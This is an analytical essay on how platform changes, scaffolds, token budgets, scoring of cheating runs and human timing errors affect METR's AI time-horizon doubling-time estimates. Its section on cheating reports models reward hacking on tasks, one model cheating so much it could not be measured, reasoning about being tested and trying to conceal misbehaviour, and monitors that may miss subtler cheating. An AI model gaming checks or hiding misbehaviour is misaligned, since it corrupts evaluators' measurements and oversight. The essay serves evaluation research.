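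These runs vary the tasks and the software one at a time, which helps separate their contributions to the January changes. For o3, the new tasks account for the increase whichever change is made first. For GPT-4o, either change alone produces most of the fall, so the contribution attributed to each depends on the order. METR's view that the software had a relatively small effect is therefore well supported for o3 and less so for GPT-4o.

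### The effect of the switch on the doubling time

GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 came out 560 days apart. On the old tasks in Vivaria, the horizon grew 31-fold between them (289/9.2), or 4.97 doublings, one every 113 days. In Inspect it grew 45-fold (270/6.0), or 5.49 doublings, one every 102 days. The doubling time is 9% shorter in Inspect, entirely because GPT-4o did worse there. A least-squares line through all five models gives a doubling time of 122 days in Vivaria and 105 in Inspect.

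The uncertainty is much larger than these differences. If the errors for the two models are independent, METR's intervals allow a two-point doubling time of roughly 80 to 195 days on Vivaria and 75 to 165 on Inspect. The gap between the platforms is less uncertain because both ran the same tasks, and the t-test suggests that GPT-4o's lower score is real. But GPT-4o's horizon is a few minutes, in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found estimates least stable. The results for the five models therefore show that new software can change the slope, but they do not establish by how much.

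The published TH1.1 series mixes the two platforms, since its estimates for the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview come from Vivaria. For the November 2023 GPT-4, both the platform and the tasks changed. If Inspect lowered that model's measured horizon by 35%, as it did GPT-4o's on the old tasks, Vivaria would have given it about 5.5 minutes on TH1.1 instead of the 3.6 minutes METR reports.

With that figure, a line fitted to the seven models that METR lists on both suites has a doubling time of 144 days, compared with 138 as published and 174 on TH1. The correction removes about a sixth of the apparent speed-up. It is probably too large, because Inspect seems to have lowered GPT-4o's horizon less on the new tasks than on the old ones.

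### Claude Code and Codex against METR's scaffolds

Some readers doubted METR's estimates because Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into their own coding tools. If Claude Code and Codex made models much more capable, estimates made with METR's simpler scaffolds would understate what people could already do with those models.

Jurkovic tested this on TH1.1. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so he added Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. He used existing versions of both tools for Inspect with small modifications, including a display of the agent's remaining tokens and automatic retries when model requests timed out. He also read the transcripts of tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's agent software, in case the set-up was at fault. In some of them, the scoring code had rejected correct answers because of extra spaces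 or line breaks, so he re-scored those runs. An automated scanner, followed by manual review, looked for cheating.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. METR repeatedly resampled the data and recalculated the time horizons, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, METR's own scaffold, in only 14.5%, which somewhat favors Triframe.

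These percentages show how consistently one scaffold won, but not how large the difference was. If the resampled differences are roughly normally distributed, Codex's 14.5% puts it about one standard error below Triframe. Estimates of a single horizon are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so such a comparison could miss a difference of 20 or 30%. Jurkovic concludes that the tools do not make a huge difference for these two models and that the same is probably true of other recent ones.

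Judging from the transcripts, the company tools may have gained so little because they are designed mostly for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code drew up a four-step plan, noticed at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that did not print the results.

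Jurkovic also considered whether the tools had too few tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million per run and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the 8-million-token limit, so he repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.

Two other weaknesses remain. OpenAI's GPT-5-Codex may work much better in Codex than GPT-5 does, although Jurkovic doubted that its horizon would be more than twice as long. He also thought that small changes, such as prompting them not to give up early, could moderately improve agents in both tools.

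METR had also seen no major improvement over its own scaffolds in earlier trials. It tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4. It also tried Codex for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gave that model a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

Which of METR's two scaffolds works better may depend on the model. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. METR used these scaffolds for its main estimates.

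### Models released in 2026

Jurkovic expected METR to repeat the comparison as new models came out, but METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research that runs to November 16, 2026, includes no second study of this kind. The evidence on Claude Code and Codex therefore ends with models from 2025. It cannot show whether the tools' advantage has grown since then, which is what matters for the doubling time.

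METR has also had less opportunity to tune its set-up for some of the newest models. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran a preliminary evaluation of the model on only 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR wanted to put a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR could not find the limit.

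In September, METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and ran a small number of evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it knew about earlier models. Such short evaluations may be enough to judge risk. But if METR added their results to a time-horizon trend that included models for which it had tuned the agent software more thoroughly, it could underestimate the newest horizons and overestimate the doubling time.

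### How many tokens a model may use

A model that runs out of tokens fails a task it might have finished with more. Kwa and colleagues tried to avoid this by setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. *Metrics of Agent Ability* (METR, 2026) points out that this plateau is not well defined if the score never stops rising. The alternative is to give every model the same spending limit, which works well if scores level off early but less well if they keep rising.

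The token budget can change the doubling time as well as the horizons. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares 80% horizons on short, self-contained hacking tasks under token limits of 2.5 million and 50 million. The larger limit raised the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. It also made the trend for models from the preceding year about 60% steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

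Longer tasks generally need more tokens. AISI looked at the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own, and found that the tokens required grow roughly as a power of the time a human needs, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Each doubling of task length therefore requires 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off runs on the longest tasks first. Because the newest models' horizons depend on those tasks, the limit lowers their measured horizons most.

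By the same rule, METR would need about twice the budget for Opus 4.6 (12-hour horizon) as for Opus 4.5 (just over five hours). Budgets matter even more for the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

AISI's comparison may exaggerate the effect somewhat. It estimates horizons at smaller budgets by counting any run that had not succeeded within the budget as a failure. An agent that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might plan its work differently. METR raises this problem for spending curves in general, but says its size is unclear.

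Software tasks seem less sensitive to the token limit, at least at the budgets that evaluators now use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 in the same ReAct-style scaffold for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). Raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million tokens improved the average score on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering problems, by only 0.3 percentage points. On TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, raising it from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points. But on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points.

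This fits Jurkovic's finding that giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely helped. Budgets of 8 to 16 million tokens were probably adequate for METR's tasks through 2025. But on TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit, so the same budgets may be too small for later models or longer tasks.

How a scaffold lets a model use its tokens can matter more than how many it uses. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeatedly, prompting them after each answer to refine it or try something different. On SWE-Bench Pro this raised success by 12.7 points, from about 53% to 66%, even when the models received no feedback on whether they were right. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, a gain of that size would lengthen a time horizon by about 80%. The tasks differ from METR's, so this result is only suggestive, but a simple loop that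 prompts the model to keep working could help more than Claude Code's elaborate features did.

Larger token budgets also cost more. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI reports an average cost of about $10 per run and a maximum below $60. At that average, METR's 1,000 or so runs would cost about $10,000 for one model in one scaffold, and testing four scaffolds on the full suite would cost about $40,000. METR's costs will differ from AISI's, but the number of runs makes it attractive to choose a scaffold on a small development set.

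Newer models can cost more to run without inflating the trend. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons for rising costs. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to the human cost of the same task. A new model that uses ten times the tokens on tasks requiring ten times as much human labour has the same relative cost as before, but if it needs ten times the tokens for the old tasks, some of its success may come from extra spending. A trend measured at a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost would exclude gains from that extra spending.

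### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Running every model in the same scaffold measures differences between the models themselves. Running each model in the best scaffold available for it measures what a skilled user could achieve with it at the time. The doubling time from the second approach therefore reflects progress in both models and scaffolds.

AISI uses the same simple scaffold and limit of 2.5 million tokens for all its hacking tasks to keep results comparable over time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). It acknowledges that this set-up understates what the leading models can do, but without the token limit they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

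Using the same set-up for every model can still bias the trend. AISI's two budgets are both fixed, yet they give trends that differ by 60%. A fixed scaffold can also cause bias. If companies increasingly train their models for particular tools, a generic scaffold will hold back the newest models most, and the doubling time will look too long. If a tester designs the scaffold around recent models, it may handicap older ones and make the doubling time look too short. Triframe could handicap models from before o1-preview in this way, since they would have to advise themselves and rate their own proposals.

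Like any measurement bias, the advantage from a better scaffold changes the slope only if it grows over time. If the best scaffold gave no benefit at first but lengthened horizons by 50% two years later, a doubling time of 131 days measured with a fixed scaffold would be about 119 days with the best scaffold for each model.

If testers choose the best scaffold for each model, the result depends on how hard they looked, and they may spend weeks on an important new release and a day on a minor one. Old estimates also still reflect the scaffolds available when they were made. Re-running a few old models in current scaffolds would show how much of the trend comes from the scaffolds. METR's trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code cannot show this, because it used the version available in April 2025.

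METR compromises by choosing a scaffold for each model, usually from two general ones, and limiting most of its adjustments to fixing spurious failures. If Jurkovic's result holds for later models, this keeps METR's estimates fairly close to those the best available scaffold would give. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a wide range of budgets and comparing model generations at the same budget. For time horizons, this would mean publishing a doubling time for each of several budgets to show whether the trend depends on the budget.

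The effects of agent software measured so far are too small to explain the difference in doubling time between TH1 and TH1.1. To shorten the doubling time from 165 days to 131, new software would have to multiply Opus 4.5's horizon by a factor 2.9 times as large as the factor for the March 2023 GPT-4. In the Vivaria and Inspect runs on the old tasks, the factor for Opus 4.5 was 1.4 times as large as the factor for GPT-4o.

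No single modern scaffold can cover the whole series back to 2019. Current scaffolds require a model to request a tool in a set format, read the output and continue over many steps. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were trained only to continue text. They could also read no more than 1,024 and 2,048 tokens at a time, respectively, which the instructions and a few command outputs would soon fill. METR would have to write a special scaffold for them, and would then be comparing different procedures again. The choice of scaffold would somewhat affect the long-run trend. If a better procedure raised GPT-2's horizon from two seconds to four, the doubling time between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 would be about 8% longer.

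## Changed scoring: runs in which the model cheated

A scoring program passes or fails each run in METR's suite, and human reviewers overrule it if the model passed by cheating. This review lowered the time horizon of one OpenAI model by 29% in November 2025. For another, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate in June 2026 was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Work that passes without cheating may still be too poor to use. Software maintainers who judged such work for METR rejected about half of it, but there is little evidence that this share has changed over time.

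### How METR finds and re-scores cheating

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. A program that checks only the final result can miss cheating, so METR also flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual review. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide on any score changes, according to METR's time-horizon page.

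Automated review became prominent in mid-2025. METR's progress report for that summer describes a monitor that read GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. METR had also used simple monitors to catalogue reward hacks by other models, and concluded that the models cheated even though they knew users would not want it. Between December 2025 and February 2026, METR improved its monitors for cheating and deliberate underperformance.

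In METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a monitor based on GPT-5 checked 385 runs on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks and flagged 27 for possible cheating. Reviewers decided that 14 of these were real reward hacks and marked them as failures. The other 13 were false alarms, which would also have been marked as failures if the monitor had been used alone.

Those 14 runs were less than 4% of the total, yet re-scoring them cut the model's horizon from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes and the upper end of the confidence interval from about 10 hours to 6. A small change in success rate is enough to shift the horizon this much. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the shift corresponds to a drop in success from 57% to 50% on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes.

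The scoring program can also fail a model unfairly. METR read failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. Without those tasks, the model's horizon rose by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same percentage. METR warns that this check is biased upwards because it covered only failed runs. Cheating affects models less evenly than these faulty tasks did, because some models cheat much more than others.

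### Counting a cheating run as a failure, a success or nothing

METR has estimated horizons under both rules for several OpenAI models. The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Date of estimate | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2.7 hours [1.3–5.8] | 3.8 hours | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 5.7 hours | about 13 hours | 2.3 |
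| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours [5–40] | over 270 hours | over 24 |

The figures for GPT-5.4 are less reliable than the others because they come from an AI-generated news item by Smith, which relays METR's preliminary results and gives no intervals. METR's estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 uses the strict rule, which counts cheating as failure.

Neither rule measures exactly what a model could do if it worked honestly. Take tasks of one length, and let s be the share of runs that succeed honestly and c the share that pass by cheating. Let q be the chance that the model would have solved the task honestly in the runs where it cheated. Its honest success rate is then

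s + q · c

The strict rule assumes that q is 0, and the lenient rule assumes that it is 1. A third option is to discard the cheating runs, which gives a success rate of s / (1 − c). This assumes that the model would have done as well in those runs as in the rest.

If 40% of runs succeed honestly and 20% cheat, the success rate is 40% under the strict rule, 60% under the lenient rule and 50% if the cheating runs are discarded. If the strict and lenient rates differed this much at every task length, the lenient horizon would be about two and a half times the strict one, with the same slope of 0.6 as before. Discarding probably overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it would have failed most of the discarded runs.

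METR tried all three rules on GPT-5.6 Sol. Discarding the cheating runs gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measurement.

The estimates are so far apart partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as the technology news site The Decoder points out. If cheating turns most of a model's failures on the longest tasks into passes, there is little data to locate the point where its success rate drops below 50%. The fitted curve then crosses that level far beyond the tasks METR tested. A horizon of 270 hours is such an extrapolation, and METR says it is well outside the range in which the suite is reliable.

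METR considered further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which together suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models on software and research tasks. This makes the 270-hour figure implausible, but it does not show that 11.3 hours is right, because the model might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated.

The better rule depends on what the measurement is for. Someone who wants finished work gains nothing from a run that only appears to succeed, so the strict rule suits forecasts of useful work. A safety evaluator worries more about underestimating a model. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR therefore also calculated a generous horizon, counting cheating as success and removing the seven faulty tasks. The result was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning.

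The amount of cheating also depends on the agent setup. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, but it thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks can influence the rate. Prompts probably don't fully explain this model's cheating, though, because OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks" in its system card, which reports the model's safety tests, according to R&D World.

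### How cheating can bend the trend

Compared with counting every pass, the strict rule lowers the horizons of models that cheat. If newer models cheat more, the rule lowers the recent end of the trend and lengthens the doubling time. However, if monitors miss more cheating in newer models, the recent horizons are too long and the measured doubling time is too short.

For models released through 2025, the choice of rule probably had little effect on the doubling time. If re-scoring made no difference to GPT-4 in March 2023, and its effect grew steadily to the 1.4-fold difference seen for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a doubling time of 131 days under the strict rule would be about 123 days under the lenient one. That 8-day difference is much smaller than the 34-day drop, from 165 to 131 days, that came with the January 2026 suite.

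In 2026 the rule for scoring runs with cheating began to matter much more. METR's estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol are about seven months apart. Under the strict rule, the horizon grew from 2.7 to 11.3 hours, a doubling time of 106 days. Under the lenient rule, it grew from 3.8 to more than 270 hours, a doubling time of at most 36 days. Both growth rates are rough because METR tested the two models on different versions of its suite, but the change of version cannot explain the threefold difference between the rates, since both rules were applied to the same runs.

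The strict rule can also determine whether a model counts as record-setting. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and behind Claude Mythos. A trend line through record-setting models would therefore exclude GPT-5.6 Sol under the strict rule, but under the lenient rule the model would set the record by a wide margin and pull the line sharply upwards.

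All three models in the table are from OpenAI. Their growing ratios are good evidence that cheating increasingly affected estimates for OpenAI's models up to June 2026, but they are weak evidence about Anthropic's models, which supply several of the most important points in the recent trend. The increase may not have lasted. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from both companies are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If that holds on METR's suite, the strict rule will lower the newest models' horizons less than it lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's. A line from that model to its successors would then be steeper, partly because the later models cheat less.

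However, a fall in detected cheating is hard to interpret. METR wrote in June that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. It had some grounds for this concern, because GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being in a test, and OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to conceal misbehaviour.

There is less direct evidence on how much cheating the monitors miss. The monitor that METR used in November 2025 caught 95% of a set of reward hacks by other models. This is reassuring about familiar kinds of cheating, but the set necessarily included only hacks that someone had already found. The monitor could miss much more if a newer model cheats in subtler ways.

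Undetected cheating would have a modest effect on the trend if it were no more common than the cheating METR caught in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If it had inflated horizons by a factor that grew steadily from 1 to 1.4 between March 2023 and November 2025, a measured doubling time of 131 days would correspond to a true one of about 140. Missing even part of the cheating could matter far more for a model that cheats as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

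Changes in monitoring could bias the trend in the opposite direction. METR introduced and then improved its automated monitors while the series was running, so newer models may have faced closer scrutiny than older ones. Any cheating that went unnoticed in early 2025 would make the horizons measured then too long and later growth look slower. METR could check this by running its current monitors on stored transcripts from older models and re-scoring them by one standard. This would work even for models that companies have since withdrawn.

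### Passing the tests without being usable

Even when a model doesn't cheat, passing shows only that its work satisfied the tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, which had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a ReAct scaffold, passed the developers' tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). This roughly matches its time horizon of about an hour.

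METR then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand, leaving out runs in which the model had not done the work itself. None was ready to merge into the project's main code. Four had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of these four, about a third of the time the original work took.

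Zero out of four is weak evidence about how often passing work is usable. If half of such work were good enough to merge, four failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. In a comment on METR's post on the forum LessWrong, one of the researchers warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The two projects also have unusually high standards, and METR had done little to tune the agent for them.

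In a larger study by METR (2026), published in March, four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models had proposed for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and they did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

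After this adjustment, the models' success rates were still 24 percentage points lower than under automatic scoring, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some of the rejected fixes were just untidy, while others broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the problem. METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments.

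The study's evidence about the rate of progress is much weaker. The success rate judged by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the success rate on the automatic tests (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that were state of the art at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). The difference also varied between projects, and in scikit-learn, one of the three, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones, though not significantly.

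The share of usable work can rise more slowly in percentage points than the pass rate even if the time horizons for both grow equally fast. Suppose half of all passing work is usable, whatever the model or task length. If a new model raises the pass rate from 40% to 80%, the share of usable work rises from 20% to 40%, and the gap between the two widens from 20 points to 40. But the task length at which a model passes half the time is also the length at which it produces usable work a quarter of the time, so these two horizons double at the same rate. The doubling time would change only if the usable fraction changed from one generation of models to the next.

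The level could still shift a great deal. A model with a 128-minute horizon and the same slope of 0.6 passes about 95% of four-minute tasks. If only half of its passing work were usable, it would produce usable work on fewer than half of those tasks, so its 50% horizon for usable work would be under four minutes. This is an extreme case, since reviewers probably find less to object to in very short tasks, but it shows why a two-hour horizon on automatically scored tasks is a poor guide to how much work a company could hand over without checking it.

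The usable fraction could rise or fall. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, which may improve their scores faster than the quality of their work. But METR suggests that AI judges could supply a training signal for qualities such as clear documentation. In the maintainers' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so at least one new model narrowed the gap. GPT-5, which came out between those two, was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. With only five models, a difference between companies can easily be mistaken for a trend over time.

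## The human yardstick: measured and guessed completion times

METR had no valid timing for 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, so it used an expert's estimate of how long each task takes. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, 26 have no timing. Errors in the times for these long tasks are the main threat to the doubling-time estimate, because they affect the newest models' horizons most. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted on November 29, 2026, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every assumption tested, but the data needed to test one important bias were missing.

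### How a task gets its length

The professionals METR hires to time its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the result is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two and a half. In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer across the suite.

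According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), METR recruited these people for the HCAST tasks mostly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 recruits made 563 attempts, or about four each. They earned $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest.

If nobody attempts a task, or nobody succeeds, a METR researcher estimates how long it would take a human, sometimes after consulting an expert. For some tasks, METR uses the time someone took while checking that the task worked. METR revised the human completion times for 26 tasks in January 2026, but the effect of these changes alone is unknown.

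METR had human timings for six of the tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and for five in TH1.1. Timing people gets more expensive as tasks get longer, so the shortage of timings is a more pressing problem for the tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026.

### Why errors on long tasks change the slope

GPT-4 fails almost every eight-hour task. Its fitted curve would barely change if METR listed those tasks as four or sixteen hours long instead, because the curve predicts failure at either length. But for a model that solves about half of those tasks, doubling their listed length would roughly double its horizon.

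Suppose four models come out 14 months apart and their true horizons double every seven months. Suppose also that METR has the right times for short tasks but lists all tasks that take four hours or more at twice their true length, or all of them at half.

| Release | True horizon | Long tasks listed at double | Long tasks listed at half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
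| Month 14 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Month 28 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Month 42 | 16 hours | 32 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling time of the fitted line | 7.0 months | 5.8 months | 8.8 months |

When the long tasks are listed at twice their true length, the plot also shows a false acceleration. The horizon appears to double every 4.7 months between months 14 and 28, and then growth returns to its earlier pace.

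Kwa thought errors of this kind would have little effect on the long-run doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. A twofold error at the top adds or removes only one doubling. But his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured completion times. If METR systematically misjudges their length, it could be wrong about how much progress accelerated in 2025. The leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to five that year, so estimates of those horizons depended increasingly on tasks with guessed times.

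### How large the errors are

Some tasks have timings from several successful attempts, and some have both a timing and an estimate that METR made beforehand. For METR's March 2026 note, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, used these tasks to measure the errors in timings and estimates. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's "true" length, meaning the average time over many people. For estimates, the factor was four. When three successful attempts are averaged, 80% of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.8, but estimates don't benefit from this averaging.

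The estimates may be less accurate than this. In a forum comment, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of them were within a factor of three of the measured time, whereas the note's figures imply about 70%. The difference may not matter much, since Tomas Korenblit independently refitted the horizon data with a model that allows for errors in the human times and found that assuming the larger error changed the results little.

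Random errors in time estimates distort the top of the range more than the rest. If eight tasks take four hours, two take sixteen, and each estimate is equally likely to be double or half the true time, then on average five tasks will be listed at eight hours, and four of those really take four hours. Overestimates are more common in that group because there are more short tasks to overestimate than long ones to underestimate. TH1.1 contains nothing longer than about 30 hours, so its longest listed times are probably too long on the whole, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

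Barry estimated the inflation in two ways. Capping all human times at eight hours reduced recent models' horizons by 10–15%. He also added random error to the times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without error. This second method made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5, but it reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry considered a reduction of 25–40% plausible for that model but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, also declined to take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because the human times for so many of the long tasks are guesses.

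A correction of that size changes the three-year trend modestly and the one-year trend more. Between GPT-4 (March 2023, with a horizon of about four minutes) and Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the horizon doubled every 141 days on the published estimate and every 155 days on the corrected one. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, about an hour) and Opus 4.6, it doubled every 97 days on the published estimate and every 118 days on the corrected one. Overestimated task lengths could therefore account for part of the very rapid growth in the year to February 2026, as Cunningham feared.

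### The reanalysis of November 2026

METR treats each human time as exactly known when it calculates horizons and their confidence intervals. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler dropped that assumption and accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the guesswork in the times for tasks that no person completed, all of which METR's calculation leaves out.

Accounting for errors in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. This increase is small given how rough the individual times are, which suggests that independent errors largely cancel across many tasks. If the errors in the human times are independent of the other errors, they add about 30% to the variance (1.14² ≈ 1.30), so the choice of tasks still contributes most of the uncertainty.

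A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3, because errors in the same direction do not cancel. Barry's analysis gives a similar spread between attempts, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of about 2.2. An unusually fast or slow group of experts could therefore make a five-hour horizon look like two hours or eleven hours, respectively.

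METR leaves out people's failed attempts because they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. A failed six-hour attempt could instead count as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. If that range reflects differences between models, it has little effect on the slope of the horizon trend. Even with the smallest increase for GPT-4 and the largest for Opus 4.5, the horizon would double about 6.7 times between them instead of about 6.5.

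ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias that would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. Suppose these people work twice as fast as the typical expert whom METR uses for short tasks. METR would then list a task that takes the typical expert 16 hours as an eight-hour task. The right-hand column of the table above shows the effect. The newest horizons look too short, and the measured doubling time is 8.8 months when the true one is seven.

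Skill may vary with the type of task. METR says that the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted its machine-learning or cybersecurity tasks. If the long tasks are more often machine-learning problems, as the RE-Bench ones are, less experienced people may have attempted them, which would bias the trend the other way. But years of experience are a crude measure of speed.

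METR could probably settle this from its own records. Each HCAST recruit attempted about four tasks, so an analyst could estimate each person's speed relative to others on the same tasks and adjust the task lengths accordingly. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

### Objections to the people and their pay

Witkin objected to almost every part of the timing procedure. He thought that three or so successful attempts per task, by people from METR's own network, could not represent software engineers in general. He also objected to hourly pay because slower work earned more. Only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus, so most people could not expect to win it.

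The payment rules support his point about the incentive, but they also suggest the incentive affects only the level of the trend. The speed bonus equalled the average time on the task multiplied by the person's hourly rate, so working 20% slower than average was profitable unless it cut the chance of being fastest by more than 20 percentage points. Because pay and bonus both grow in proportion to task length, the temptation is about the same on a one-hour task as on a ten-hour one. If people gave in to it equally, all their times would be too long by a similar factor.

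Motivation could still matter more on the longest tasks. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different horizon, based on where a model's success curve crosses that of the people METR timed. If well-motivated experts would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, Opus 4.5's horizon on that measure drops to 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when models match people moves much less, from early to late 2026.

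Unfamiliarity with the work probably affects completion times more than pay does. When METR compared its hired experts with its own engineers on problems from METR's codebase, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. If that ratio held for the whole suite, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would be 18 to 64 minutes for an insider. At a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach any given horizon in insiders' time 10 to 18 months later than on METR's current scale. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for this reason.

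An error that affected all the HCAST times equally would not affect the SWAA times to the same degree, because METR timed the SWAA tasks, which take seconds, differently. If the HCAST times were five times too long and the SWAA times were right, the true doubling time from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 would be about 21% longer than measured. The trend since 2023 would not change, because all the models in it have horizons of minutes or hours.

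Witkin's most serious objection is that the error grows with task length. He argued that a specialist could save little time on a very short task but a great deal on a long one. Using specialists would then compress the range of human times and lengthen the doubling time, as in the table column where METR lists long tasks at double their length.

The evidence on unfamiliarity mostly points the other way. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the times of short tasks most. If it makes up half of a ten-minute task, a model with a measured horizon of ten minutes has a true horizon of five, and growth from that model to the newest ones is one doubling greater than it looks. METR's timings of six SWE-bench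 tasks also showed a much larger excess on short fixes than on long ones. However, a specialist's advantage may differ from that of someone who only knows the code.

Witkin also expected proper confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous. He was right that METR's intervals omit this uncertainty and that individual times are very rough. Ten months later, ErnestScribbler's 14% figure suggested that random errors in these times add little to the uncertainty of a horizon. Similar trends on other benchmarks are weaker reassurance about systematic errors because, as Witkin noted in a comment on Transformer, many of those benchmarks also use annotators' guesses of how long tasks take.

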